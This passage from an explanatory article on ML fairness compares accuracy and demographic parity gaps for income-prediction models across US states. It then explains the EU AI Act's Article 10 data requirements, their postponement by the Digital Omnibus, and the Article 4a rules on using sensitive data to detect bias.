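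When a model is trained on such a survey, these random errors make a small group's patterns harder to learn and make fairness tests on that group less reliable.

### Using a model in another state

Ding and colleagues trained a model on one state's ACSIncome records and tested it on the other 49 states. Accuracy varied widely, as did the gap between the rates at which White and Black people received positive predictions, and either could get better or worse.

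Even when Ding and colleagues set each group's threshold so that the model satisfied demographic parity in its home state, the model could violate it elsewhere. Suppose that in one state, thresholds of 0.5 for White people and 0.4 for Black people give 35 percent of each group a positive prediction. In a state where the two groups have more similar jobs, the same thresholds would give Black people positive predictions more often than White people. In a state where their jobs differ more, Black people could still get positive predictions less often.

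The threshold adjustment used to enforce fairness also lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent in some states and by close to 5 percent in others, so the result from one state is not a reliable estimate for another.

The year the data came from mattered less than the place. A national model trained on data from 2014 became slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, while its demographic parity gap stayed almost constant. Four years is a short period, though, and a recession or a large change in wages might have had more effect.

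Ding and colleagues also compared one national model with a separate model for each state. The gap is the rate of positive predictions for White people minus the rate for Black people:

| | One national model | A model for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no adjustment | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| Gap, no adjustment | 17.7 points | 16.9 points |
| Accuracy, adjusted thresholds | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| Gap, adjusted thresholds | 0.3 points | −0.6 points |

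The state models were more accurate even though each had, on average, about one-fiftieth of the records, so for this task data from the right place was more useful than much more data from elsewhere. This may be partly because state of residence isn't among the ten ACSIncome inputs. If a certain kind of worker has a 60 percent chance of a high income in Massachusetts and a 40 percent chance in Mississippi, the national model has to give workers in both states the same score. Adding the state as an input might capture much of the benefit without splitting up the data, which would matter in states with few Black residents.

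The last row of the table illustrates another choice, which is whether the model should be fair within each state or across the country. It may be unable to do both, because demographic parity can hold exactly in every state and still fail nationally. Suppose a country has two states, and everyone in one has a 40 percent chance of a positive prediction while everyone in the other has a 20 percent chance. If 60 percent of Black people and 50 percent of White people live in the first state, the national rates are 32 percent for Black people and 30 percent for White people.

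### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets legal requirements on some of these questions for high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 10, the training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. They must also reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which it will be used, to the extent that the purpose requires.

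The Act therefore comes closest to the idea that training data should match the place where the model is used. A hiring model trained on a perfect sample of French workers could fall short if a company sells it for use in Poland. The results on American states suggest that this mismatch is the right concern.

The provider has some control over the standard it must meet. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, "intended purpose" means the use that the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions, marketing material and technical documentation. A company with data only from France can therefore limit the stated purpose to France. That seems reasonable, because buyers then know where the model might fail.

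Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. This should cover wrong labels as well as missing people, which matters because wrong labels did much more harm in the experiments.

The Act doesn't specify how representative the data must be or how large a gap between groups is too large. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* criticizes the rules for not defining how to detect and reduce bias in practice. Technical standards could supply the details, but they are late, which lawmakers gave as one reason for postponing the duties.

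The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 10 and took effect on 27 July 2026. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, Article 10 now applies from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

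A system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could start selling a credit model trained on unrepresentative data in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company can't compute a true positive rate for each ethnic group without knowing people's ethnicity. EU data protection law restricts the use of such information, along with data on health, religion, sexual orientation and some other matters. (Sex and age aren't on that list, so checking an income model for a gap between women and men is legally simpler.)

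The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. To show why this is needed, the European Union cites risk-scoring tools for permits and licences, which can shut some groups out of public services.

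The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

- No other data would do the job, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
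- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Article 4a already applies, so a company may now use ethnicity data to check a hiring model for bias, more than a year before Article 10 requires it to look for bias. For systems that aren't high-risk, Article 4a permits such checks but explicitly does not require them.

The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected to this approach in a briefing before the final vote. It argued that the Omnibus made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users, and that this was especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. Its criticism of the missing duties is fair, but disability usually counts as health data, so without some permission of this kind, a company couldn't find out whether its model fails disabled people. According to the National Law Review, the EU's two data protection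 bodies accepted such processing in January 2026, provided it was strictly necessary, clearly limited in scope and subject to strong safeguards. The final text uses the words "strictly necessary".

Two of the conditions could interfere with good testing. Retraining a model can change its gaps between groups, so a company that deletes its data on ethnicity after one correction may have to collect it again to test the next version. The ban on access by other parties could also make it harder to hire an outside auditor, although regulators may allow auditors who work under the company's control. A company that expects to retrain often could ask a new random sample of people for their ethnicity before each test and explain clearly why it wants to know.
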